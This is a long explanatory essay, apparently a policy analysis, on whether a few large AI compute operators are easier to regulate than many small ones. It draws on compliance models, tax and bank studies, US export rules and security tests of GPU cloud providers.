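# Why a few large compute operators are easier to regulate than many small ones

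## What "easier to regulate" means, and how few compute operators there are

Modern AI systems run on specialized chips, which companies install by the thousands in data centers. "Compute" is the computing power these chips provide. A compute operator is a company that owns or runs data centers with AI chips, either for its own use or to rent to customers. The largest are the five US "hyperscalers": Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. There are more "neoclouds", which are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The biggest neocloud is CoreWeave.

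Developers of the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, both to train a model and to run it for millions of users. Few companies have capacity on that scale, which is called frontier compute. Many proposals for governing AI therefore rely on compute operators, because a government that cannot inspect every AI developer might still supervise the few companies whose chips the developers use. Whether five large operators are easier to supervise than five hundred small ones depends on what "easier" means, which can be several things.

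### What an operator can do for a government

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for "compute providers", its term for compute operators. As securers, they can guard their buildings, networks and hardware to keep thieves from copying models. As record keepers, they can store who used how much compute and when, so that investigators can trace an incident back to a customer. As verifiers, they can check who their customers are, using the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that come from banking, and whether a job declared as several small training runs is really one big one. As enforcers, they can cut customers off.

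When Heim and colleagues wrote, operators could do some of these things more easily than others. They could easily close accounts and keep records, since they already logged usage for billing. They could probably also use data they already had to recognize a large training run and estimate how many calculations it took. To check which data went into a model, or to block a particular model, they would have had to look inside the customer's code. Heim and colleagues thought the usual security protections were good enough against opportunists but too weak against expert attackers with money and patience.

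Governments have used companies in this way before. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding. Banks keep customer records and act to stop illicit money flows. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began to extend the practice to compute, with identity checks on foreign customers and reports on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

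### Where the claim comes from

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) credit T. Hwang (2018) as among the first to point out what compute could do for AI governance. Their paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the argument systematically by comparing compute with the other inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and talent.

They argue that compute has four useful properties. Governments can detect it, because large AI projects need big, power-hungry buildings; they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Its holder can deny others access, if necessary by unplugging the chip, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is easy to quantify, since chips have known specifications and inspectors can count them. And its supply chain is concentrated. When they wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data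 center graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the machines TSMC depends on. They argue that this concentration strengthens the other three properties.

Most of that concentration is in chipmaking, which doesn't guarantee that there are few operators, because one factory can supply a thousand buyers. Sastry and colleagues make two narrower observations about operators. A few large companies dominate cloud computing, and a relatively small number of data centers house much of the compute behind frontier models. They add that the supply chain could change, which could make compute easier or harder to govern.

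Heim and colleagues argue that one operator typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach all of them through that operator. The operator can also identify the few customers who use enough compute to matter and leave everyone else alone. Banks do similar work to combat money laundering, and the paper says that operators with frontier compute are "much fewer in number than banks".

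Both arguments depend mainly on the small number of operators, which gives a government few places to look. But a government also needs the operators to obey, and their wealth and what they stand to lose may matter more for that than their number.

### Four tasks and three measures

A regulator of compute has to find the operators, see what they do, get them to comply, and punish those that do not.

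Hyperscalers are easy to find because they build on the scale of power plants, but smaller operators are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Most of the smuggled chips appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia, though Epoch AI assumed, rather than found, that none came through the biggest buyers. The upper end of the estimate is more than five times the lower end, which reflects how little outsiders can see of the small end of the market.

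A regulator has a limited number of trained staff to check what operators do. Its supervisory bandwidth is the number of operators those staff can examine properly at one time. Whether an operator complies depends partly on its willingness and partly on its compliance capacity, meaning the people, money and systems it has to do what the rule requires. Punishment works if the regulator or a court can reach something the operator owns. An operator with buildings, bank accounts and a legal entity in the country has a fixed presence there, while a reseller with a website and a foreign address may have none.

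"A few large operators" also combines three facts about a market that can vary separately: how many operators there are, how big each one is, and what share of all compute the largest few hold, which is called concentration. If five companies owned 71% of the world's compute, concentration would be the same whether ten others or a thousand owned the remaining 29%.

An operator with a small share of the world's compute can still have enough to matter for regulation, because the total keeps growing. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an operator with 1% of the total held about 200,000. That is roughly twice what Epoch estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2023.

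The number of operators mostly affects how easily a regulator can find them and see what they do. Their size mostly affects how easily it can make them comply and punish them if they don't, though large companies can also fight back. Concentration measures the share of the world's compute a government covers if it successfully regulates the biggest firms. That share is the right figure for some purposes, but covering 71% of compute may achieve little against a weakest-link harm, which a single non-compliant operator can cause however well the others behave.

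### When an operator complies

An operator that faces a rule can obey it, or ignore it and hope. The economist Gary Becker gave this choice its standard form in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), where a person breaks the law if the expected gain exceeds the punishment weighted by the chance of suffering it. Adapted to a compute operator, the condition for complying is:

C < p × (kF + R + G)

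C is the cost of complying, including any business the operator loses by turning customers away. The chance that the regulator catches a violation is p. F is the fine, and k is the share of it that the regulator can collect. R is the loss of reputation that follows, and G is the loss of government business.

The common reasons for expecting large operators to behave better involve different terms. A regulator with few firms to examine can examine each one more often, which raises p. Compliance costs tend to grow more slowly than the firm, so C is small next to what a large operator has at stake. A famous company has more to lose through R, and a government contractor has more to lose through G. Their buildings cannot move, which keeps k close to 1 and also raises p a little, since inspectors know where to go.

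Dividing C by the bracket gives the lowest chance of detection at which compliance pays. In an invented example, a rule costs a large operator $40 million to follow, and getting caught breaking it would cost a $200 million fine, $300 million in reputation and $500 million in government contracts. The bracket is $1 billion, so the operator complies if it thinks its chance of getting caught is above 4%. A small operator pays only $4 million to comply. It faces the same fine, but a court can reach only $10 million of its assets, and it has $2 million of reputation and no government contracts to lose. Its bracket is $12 million, so it complies only if it thinks its chance of getting caught is at least one in three. If both operators expect a 10% chance of getting caught, only the large one complies.

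Doubling the fine does not help with the small operator. The government can still collect only $10 million from it, so k halves when F doubles and kF stays the same. A government can save money by raising fines and inspecting less, since fines cost it almost nothing, but this works only on offenders who can pay.

The advantage of size can also vanish when a rule affects a big customer, because C grows. By May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use data centers belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A large operator can keep records cheaply, but a rule that obliged it to cut off a customer of that size would make C far larger than the $1 billion bracket above, even if detection were certain.

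The model leaves out firms that comply because they think it is right, including some that would comply even when cheating is profitable. It also leaves out firms that mean to comply but fail because nobody read the rule properly or the logging system broke. Higher fines do not prevent such failures; guidance and simpler rules might do more. The model also treats p and F as fixed, but a company with enough lobbyists may get both lowered. This is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

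### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its newsletter gives the rise as from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the exact percentages should be read as approximate. Google has by far the most compute, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that compute comes from chips Google designed itself.

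Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch estimates the numbers from sales. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, told investors that the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, accounted for about half of its data center revenue for most of 2024 and 2025. Epoch divides that half among the hyperscalers using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed there, Nvidia chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget in 2025, just as Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch raised the figure to about 13%. Epoch also adds a few percent to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they buy at a discount, and it credits Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to those companies.

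The total for the five is probably more reliable than the split between them, since Nvidia's statements constrain the total. The H100-equivalent compares chips by peak speed at one type of calculation, which may differ from their performance in use. The data also miss some owners.

Epoch estimates that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and xAI about 550,000, or about 4% and 3% of the world total. Together with the five, they held a little under four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining sixth or so, which Epoch cannot fully break down, is spread among dozens of neoclouds, national projects in countries such as France and Canada that overlap with them, companies like Tesla, and whoever ended up with the smuggled chips. A regulator could meet the heads of all seven companies together,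 but covering the last sixth would take a licensing office and a customs service.

Newer sales figures suggest that the five companies' share may have stopped rising. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to hyperscale customers in the quarter that ended in October 2026, and $47.5 billion to everyone else. Sales to hyperscale customers had grown 71% in a year and sales to the rest 195%, which implies that the rest went from about 31% of Nvidia's data center sales to 44%. These are new purchases, which take time to change who owns the stock. The figures also leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Nvidia's "hyperscale" group may not match Epoch's five companies.

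The trend is also uneven. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) notes in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* that the share of the other buyers slipped from 45.3% in the previous quarter as Nvidia became more selective about which neoclouds it helped finance. Nvidia had $32 billion of lease commitments directly with neoclouds at the time. The number of compute operators therefore depends partly on Nvidia's willingness to finance them.

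### Owning compute and using it

Epoch's ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, and the developers of the best-known models own very few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how many chips five leading developers were using in December 2025, and those estimates look quite different from the ownership figures.

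| Company | Compute owned, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Compute used for its AI models, December 2025 (median and 90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google | about 5 million | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million), by Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million), by Meta Superintelligence Labs |
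| xAI, now part of SpaceX | about 0.55 million | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) |

Epoch's figure for OpenAI is among the better ones, because OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates the number of chips from that. The figure for Anthropic rests largely on an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch has to guess how much of each company's huge chip fleet goes to its AI lab and how much to other uses, such as cloud customers, advertising and video feeds.

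The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The 71% figure covers all AI compute, including chips used to choose which advertisements to show, so it does not directly measure who controls frontier compute.

Regulation is easier when one company owns the compute and another uses it, because the owner can keep records on the user and check its claims. In 2025, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta, however, run much of their AI work on their own machines. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to internal use, so that no company can escape a rule by not calling itself a customer, but a company checking its own AI lab is a weaker safeguard than a supplier checking a client.

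It is also harder to tell who is responsible for compute that changes hands more than once. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it out again, which puts two operators between the chip and the customer. It also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for it and may not have controlled it, and suggests it could be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. A regulator writing a rule for "operators" or "users" would have to define in law which company counts as each in such cases.

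## How many operators a regulator's staff can watch

The number of operators a regulator can supervise depends on how many staff it has and how much of their time each operator takes. Some of that time is the same whatever the operator's size. An examiner has to learn who runs the company, how it keeps its records, which subsidiary owns which building and whom to call when a report looks wrong. The regulator has to do this work 200 times if 200 companies own the compute, but only five times if five companies own the same amount.

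### A worked example

The staffing numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator needs 2 full-time staff to examine an operator properly every year, plus 0.4 for each 1% of the world's AI compute that the operator holds. To examine five operators that together hold 71%, the hyperscalers' share at the end of 2025, the regulator would need 5 × 2 + 71 × 0.4, or about 38 staff. If 200 operators held the same 71%, it would need 200 × 2 + 71 × 0.4, or about 428, because each operator takes 2 staff regardless of its size.

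A regulator with 38 examiners and 200 operators could examine each operator about once every eleven years. Even if an examination always exposed a violation, an operator breaking the rules would have only a 9% chance of being caught in any given year. The small operator in the earlier example on compliance would obey the rules only if it thought that chance was at least one in three.

The real market has a few large operators and many small ones. On the same assumptions, about 45 staff could cover the seven largest, which hold a little under four-fifths of the world's compute. If another 100 operators shared a sixth of the world's compute, covering those 100 would take about 207 staff.

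All of this assumes that the variable part of the work grows in proportion to size, but it may grow faster. An examiner of a large operator has to check how its parts connect, such as which data centers work together on one job and which subsidiary resells capacity to which customer. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the possible connections, from 45 pairs among ten parts to 190 among twenty. Bank supervisors already treat the largest banks differently by keeping examiners there permanently.

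In every column of the table, an operator with 1% of world compute takes 2.4 staff. The columns differ only in how fast the variable part of the staffing grows with an operator's size. Doubling the size multiplies that part by about 2.8 in the middle column and by 4 in the last.

| Equal-sized operators sharing 71% of compute | Staff needed if work grows in proportion to size | Staff needed if it grows with size to the power 1.5 | Staff needed if it grows with the square of size |
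|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 117 | 413 |
| 32 | 92 | 106 | 127 |
| 200 | 428 | 417 | 410 |

In the last column, examining five operators takes as many staff as examining 200. The break-even point is about 0.4 staff per squared percentage point of compute, and above that the fragmented market needs fewer staff. The break-even point is lower if the five operators are unequal, as they are in practice. If Google holds 25% of compute and the other four hold 11.5% each, examining the five takes about 472 staff.

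The square is an extreme assumption, since it implies that an operator of Google's size needs about 250 examiners. Under the less extreme middle column, five operators still need far fewer examiners than 200 operators do. But in both of the faster-growing columns, a market of a few dozen medium-sized operators needs fewer examiners than a market of five. The work could also grow more slowly than size, if a company runs all its data centers on one logging system that examiners need to check only once. The bandwidth argument therefore depends on how fast complexity grows with size, and there is little data on that for compute operators.

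### Better-staffed tax offices in Indonesia and Spain

There is better evidence on whether staff per firm matters, and most of it comes from tax collection, where governments can measure compliance in money. *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates* (Basri, Felix and colleagues, 2021) studied a reform in Indonesia that moved the largest several hundred corporate taxpayers in each region into a special office. Basri was the country's finance minister in 2013 and 2014, after the period studied. The firms owed the same taxes under the same procedures as before, and the staff had about the same experience as staff elsewhere. Each account representative and each auditor in the special offices handled 17 to 26 firms, compared with 56 to 125 firms, plus hundreds or thousands of individual taxpayers, in the ordinary offices.

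The firms that moved were larger than those that stayed, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Basri and colleagues weighted the remaining firms until, as a group, they matched the moved firms on region, revenue and tax paid in 2005, the last year before the reform. They compared how the two groups' payments changed between 2003 and 2011. Payments in both groups had followed similar paths before the reform, which makes it more likely that the reform caused the gap that opened afterwards.

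The moved firms paid 127% more tax over the next six years than they otherwise would have. The extra supervision cost the government about $800 per firm per year and brought in about $52,000. Indonesia would have had to raise the top rate on all firms from 30% to 38% to collect as much corporate income tax.

Most of the money came from business that firms had previously kept off the books. Reported revenue rose by 75% and reported costs rose about as fast, so profit margins hardly changed. On average, the moved firms received no more letters about late or underpaid value-added tax than they would have in an ordinary office. The effect kept growing although staffing stayed level. Firms may have expected staff in a better-staffed office to notice what staff in an overloaded one would miss, which is a rise in p, the chance of detection in the compliance model. Better service may also explain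 some of the effect, since firms said in a survey that they were more satisfied with the special offices. The study cannot separate these two explanations.

In Indonesia's ordinary offices, which were short of staff, officials concentrated on the largest firms, so a growing firm could expect more audits and letters. In the special offices, attention depended much less on size. A compute regulator with too few staff would probably also concentrate on the hyperscalers and leave smaller operators mostly alone.

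Some Spanish firms kept their reported revenue down to avoid a better-staffed tax office. Since 1995 the tax authority has had a special unit for firms with more than €6 million of annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per taxpayer than other offices, and its auditors are more experienced. Firms on either side of the threshold face the same tax rates and paperwork. Among firms reporting between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007, *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) found far more just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would have. It estimates that the firms that reacted cut their reported revenue by €276,000 to €520,000, or roughly 5% to 9%. Firms that gave up or hid that much revenue to avoid the unit presumably expected it to find problems in their returns.

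The Spanish case also shows how a government can end up with less capacity to watch each firm without cutting staff. The €6 million threshold stayed fixed while prices and the economy grew, and the number of firms in the unit rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, while the number of staff stagnated. A compute regulator that set its threshold as a fixed number of chips would have the same problem sooner, because the world's stock of AI chips grows much faster than an economy does.

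A company can also stay below a threshold by splitting up, and the Spanish tax agency has documented firms doing this. The unit counts each legal entity separately unless a group files its taxes as one (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez 2017, appendix to the published version). A subsidiary that files separately and has €5 million of revenue therefore stays outside the unit, however large its parent is. To prevent this, a threshold for compute operators would have to add up everything under one owner.

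### Detection without inspectors

Large firms may be caught breaking rules more often than small ones, even without inspections. Rich countries audit few taxpayers and impose fairly low penalties, so a model like Becker's predicts much more cheating than tax offices find. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that information from third parties explains the difference. They cite US figures showing that people evade tax on 56% of income when there is little or no reporting by anyone else, and on less than 5% when employers, banks or others report it in detail.

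Kleven and colleagues argue that a large firm would find it hard to sustain an agreement with its workers to report lower wages and share the tax savings. A complex business needs accurate payroll and sales records, and any of the many people who use them could give the government proof. Someone might do so after a quarrel with the boss, out of moral objection, by mistake during an inspection, or for a whistleblower reward. In a family shop without proper books, the few people who know about the underreporting have little proof and less reason to come forward.

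A simplified version of the model puts numbers on this. If each of N informed employees independently has a chance e of exposing the cheating in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

p = 1 − (1 − e)^N

If e is one in a thousand, again an invented figure, p is about 1% with 10 informed employees, nearly 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. About 40 informed employees would be enough to deter the large operator in the earlier example, but deterring the small one would take about 400.

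Kleven and colleagues find that tax compliance is higher where firms are larger, both across countries and across firms within a country. This fits their theory, although large firms differ from small ones in many other ways. They attribute modern governments' ability to collect so much tax to the rise of large firms with rigorous accounts rather than to tougher auditing.

### From tax to compute

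Some of this applies to compute. Operators already log usage for billing, and their customers keep records too, so a false report about a rented cluster would have to match the records of two companies. Kleven and colleagues cite an experiment in Chile by Pomeranz in which threatening firms with an audit had much less effect on sales that both buyer and seller reported, apparently because the double record already deterred cheating. When Google and Meta use their own chips, there is no customer to keep a second set of records, which is one more reason internal use is harder to supervise.

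But the N in the model counts only people who know about a violation, and there may be few of them at a compute operator. Workers all know what they earn, but the people who replace broken servers in a data center usually can't tell whose job is running on them, let alone whether it breaks a rule. Data centers also need few people relative to the money invested in them, so a neocloud could hold 1% of the world's compute with a smaller staff than a department store. A hyperscaler has many more employees, but perhaps only a few dozen of them know enough about a particular customer to notice something wrong. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a violation (e), the chance that at least one does (p) is only a few percent, so inspectors would have to find most violations themselves.

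The records also cover some things much better than others. In Spain, firms tried harder to stay out of the special unit in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, where transactions leave more of a paper trail. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that auditors and paper trails make each other more effective, so extra auditors achieve most where there are records to check. For compute, that favors rules about quantities, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. An operator can bill a customer without knowing who ultimately owns it, so there are fewer records for enforcing rules on identity.

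Firms may also shift their cheating to whatever the regulator can't verify. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal found that when Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' sales, some firms reported higher costs instead. A compute operator whose totals the regulator can check might still give false information about a customer, or let one customer spread a large training run over several accounts.

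The tax studies provide little evidence about how hard very large firms are to examine. The Indonesian firms had average revenues of about $1.3 million, and the government did not release data on the country's 200 largest taxpayers because doing so might have identified them. The studies show that the same firm behaves better when an official has more time for it, which is a reason to prefer a market where each operator can get more of a regulator's attention. They don't show that five very large operators need less attention than 200 smaller ones.

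A tax office that more than doubles its revenue has done very well even if some firms still cheat, but a regulator trying to prevent a weakest-link harm cannot settle for high average compliance. Extra tax staff also bring in many times what they cost, which makes it easy to ask a finance ministry for more of them. A compute regulator would find that harder, because its best results would be accidents and crimes that never happened, which no ministry can count.

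### Who would do the watching

The closest thing the United States has to a supervisor of compute operators is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Congress gave it $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year. According to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, a law firm's summary, the bureau asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, including nearly 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers posted abroad. Congress decides how many of these positions to pay for.

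Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that its investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The budget he was defending would add 370 enforcement positions.

Besides compute, those people police exports of machine tools, software, aircraft parts and much else. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries on where exported goods had ended up, and concluded 53 administrative cases, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks. In the invented example above, 200 operators needed 428 examiners, which would be about 40% of all the positions BIS has requested, while five operators needed 38, or less than 4%.

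The bureau gave itself more to watch with a new rule in November 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million of "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. An H100 has about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the rule adds up the compute in linked data centers, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting its compute among them.

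At the end of 2025 the world had enough AI compute for more than 26,000 blocks of that size. BIS could never check them all, and the rule leaves most of the checking to others. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers have to ask data centers about their customers, and that a supplier who gets no answer is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule also requires a license for most shipments of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report to BIS every month.

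Under this arrangement, BIS doesn't have to review a license application for every American data center in those countries, but its staff must read the reports. They could manage monthly reports from a few hyperscalers. Applications from everyone else will take more time, and they come from the part of the market where most of the smuggled chips appear to have gone.

The EU and the UK have no counterpart to BIS's new data center rule. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot fine a company or order an inspection. Other regulators in both places oversee the security of cloud services. None of these bodies is responsible for checking who uses large amounts of compute and for what, so their total headcounts are a poor guide to how many operators they could supervise. Either government would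 have to recruit or borrow examiners before it could start, and with a small first team, the number of operators it had to supervise would matter even more than it does for BIS.

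## What compliance costs a large operator and a small one

A regulator's staff can only check work that the operator has done. An operator may leave the work undone because it is unwilling to do it or because it lacks the capacity to comply. A bigger fine may change the mind of an operator that skips customer checks to save money, but it will not teach an operator's staff how to trace who owns a customer.

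In the earlier model, an operator that lacks capacity has a higher cost of complying, C, because it has to build from scratch what another operator already has.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Proposals for regulating compute would mainly require operators to identify customers, record large workloads, protect buildings and networks, and report incidents. A rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required every US cloud provider to keep a written customer identification program and to make sure its foreign resellers complied too, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

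Under the export rule of November 2026, BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the checks that a foreign data center makes, including whether its customers have Chinese owners further up the chain (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A data center that changes whom it serves may need a license for chips it already has, so it can't do the checks only once.

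Each kind of compliance work has a part that costs about the same for any operator and a part whose cost grows with the operator's size. The division below is based on judgment rather than measurement.

| Duty | Mostly fixed | Grows with size |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Written procedure, screening software, someone who can trace ownership | Checks on each new customer |
| Record large workloads | A system that logs jobs and adds up usage | Storage for the logs |
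| Physical and cyber security | A security team, outside audits, a process for updating software | Guards and locks at each site, updates to each machine |
| Report incidents | A response plan, legal advice on what to report and when | Investigation of each incident |

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five employees, whether they watch a thousand chips or a million.

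Suppose the fixed work costs $4 million a year. That is 0.008% of revenue for an operator with $50 billion of compute revenue, and 10% for an operator with $40 million. If the work that grows with size costs another 0.072% of revenue, the large operator pays $36 million more and the small one about $29,000 more. Their total compliance costs are then about $40 million and $4 million, as in the earlier example, or 0.08% and about 10% of revenue.

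An operator with $40 million of revenue is large enough to matter. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would be renting out about 2,300 H100s all year, three times the number at which a Chinese customer triggers BIS's new license requirement. It would have to raise its prices by about 10% to cover the cost of compliance, while its largest competitor would need a rise of less than a tenth of a percent. If the smaller operator doesn't raise its prices, it can accept a lower profit, sell the business, or skip some of the compliance work.

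### What small banks spend

Banks provide the best figures on how compliance costs change with size. *Scale Matters* (St. Louis Fed, 2016), by Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Clark Neely, uses a survey in which state regulators asked community banks, meaning those with less than $10 billion in assets, what they spent on compliance in 2014. For the 469 banks with usable data, it compares compliance cost with noninterest expense, which is everything a bank spends except interest.

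Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7% of noninterest expense. Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion spent $1.8 million, or 2.9%. The larger banks therefore had about 33 times the noninterest expense of the smaller ones but only 11 times the compliance costs. A straight line through the two averages gives a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year, plus 2.7 cents for each dollar of noninterest expense. The fixed part would be more than two-thirds of a small bank's compliance cost and about 6% of a larger bank's. Two points give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that a substantial part of actual compliance costs grows with size.

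The St. Louis Fed economists tested whether the larger banks spent less because they complied less. They looked at the confidential ratings that examiners give each bank's management and found no sign that performance fell as size rose. Top ratings were, if anything, more common among the larger banks.

Later surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) found the same pattern, with a smaller gap. For 2014 to 2016, compliance took nearly 10% of noninterest expense at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest, according to CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*. *Too Small to Scale*, by CSBS staff members Siems and Ross, compares the smallest and largest quarters of the banks surveyed from 2015 to 2024. Each year, the smallest spent 11% to 15.5% of their payroll on compliance and the largest 6% to 10%. Compliance also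 took 50% to 64% of the smallest banks' spending on consultants, against 19% to 30% at the largest.

The banks reported these costs themselves, and small banks have a reason to exaggerate because they want lighter rules. The surveys also provide little information about the very largest companies. Still, only a great deal of exaggeration could account for the whole gap.

Compliance costs may also reduce the number of small firms. In one of the surveys, 85% of bankers said regulatory costs were important when they considered offers to buy their bank, according to Banking Exchange's *REG Burden Hits Small Hardest*. Rules for compute operators could likewise push small ones to sell to larger ones, leaving the regulator with fewer companies to supervise and customers with fewer to choose from.

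### Firms that don't understand the rule

Lack of money is not always what keeps a small firm from complying. Yapp and Fairman (2006), in *Factors affecting food safety compliance within small and medium-sized enterprises*, studied about 80 small and medium-sized catering businesses in England and Wales. They read the local authority's file on each business, interviewed the owner, and then inspected the premises to check the owner's answers.

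About 20% of the owners gave money as a reason for not complying, while 54% lacked time. In 62% of the businesses, the owner did not know enough to comply. About 42% did not understand "hazard analysis", a legal duty to work out where food could become unsafe and control the risk. Most owners waited for an inspector to tell them what was wrong. Only 16% of the businesses had effective management systems, and most of those businesses had more than 50 staff.

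In 83% of the businesses, distrust of the rules or the inspectors also led the owner to decide against complying with something. One publican saw no reason to fix cracked floor tiles because he didn't prepare food on the floor. Yapp and Fairman still attributed most of the failures to poor organization and knowledge, because the people who objected often did not understand what a rule was for. Owners who had attended a seminar or received an advisory visit had done more of what the law required.

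The study had no large companies to compare with. A wider review by the UK's Food Standards Agency found that smaller businesses tend to comply less than larger ones, though size alone does not always predict compliance. Unlike a pub, a neocloud also employs engineers and lawyers, but it may never have had to trace a customer's ownership through three countries. An advisory visit might help with that more than a fine would, but visits take staff time, and a regulator with 200 small operators would have little to spare.

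### How operators protect their machines

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rents AI chips from cloud companies and tests them. Its report *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) rated providers on ten criteria, including security, reliability and price. SemiAnalysis graded 59 of the 85 companies listed in its *GPU Cloud Reviews* and could not test the rest. The four hyperscalers that rented out chips, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, were all among the top 18. Another 22 providers were rated "underperforming", which could reflect the lack of an outside security audit, but also old chips or unfair billing.

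Some providers learned about critical security flaws in their own services only when SemiAnalysis contacted them. They resembled the caterers who waited for the inspector, although they were technology companies fixing their own product.

The firm looked more closely at security in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), testing 32 clusters from 25 providers over four months. The testers used only weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years. On some clusters they could see information about other customers, including banks, telecoms companies and, in one case, a national intelligence agency. At one provider they showed, by targeting a second account of their own, that a customer could run programs on another customer's machines.

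They found that only a handful of the neoclouds tracked security warnings automatically. Most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. As far as they knew, only one neocloud paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Microsoft and Google offered six-figure rewards for the most serious ones.

Some of these failures came from a lack of capacity and others from a lack of willingness. One provider needed several months of reminders and detailed instructions before it replaced software more than two years out of date. At another, engineers fixed the fault, but the marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword the published finding.

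The tests are limited as evidence about size. SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry and tested only providers that agreed to lend it a cluster, which may be better than those that didn't. It also did not compare the failure rates of hyperscalers and neoclouds. Microsoft's cloud passed some checks but ran an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version. In the 2025 ratings CoreWeave, a neocloud, came first, and three other neoclouds ranked above Google and Amazon. CoreWeave is very large for a neocloud, so its rank fits the idea that capacity grows with size, but Crusoe and Fluidstack also outranked Amazon and are much smaller.

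None of the ten criteria covered whether an operator knows who its customers are, so the evidence on security is better than the evidence on customer checks and records. An operator could be good at security and poor at customer checks and records, or the reverse.

Big AI developers protect themselves from weak operators. They rent whole machines and generally give the neocloud read-only access to the systems, according to Nanos and colleagues. This makes it even harder for the neocloud to stop a particular job without cutting the developer off entirely.

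### Buying compliance instead of building it

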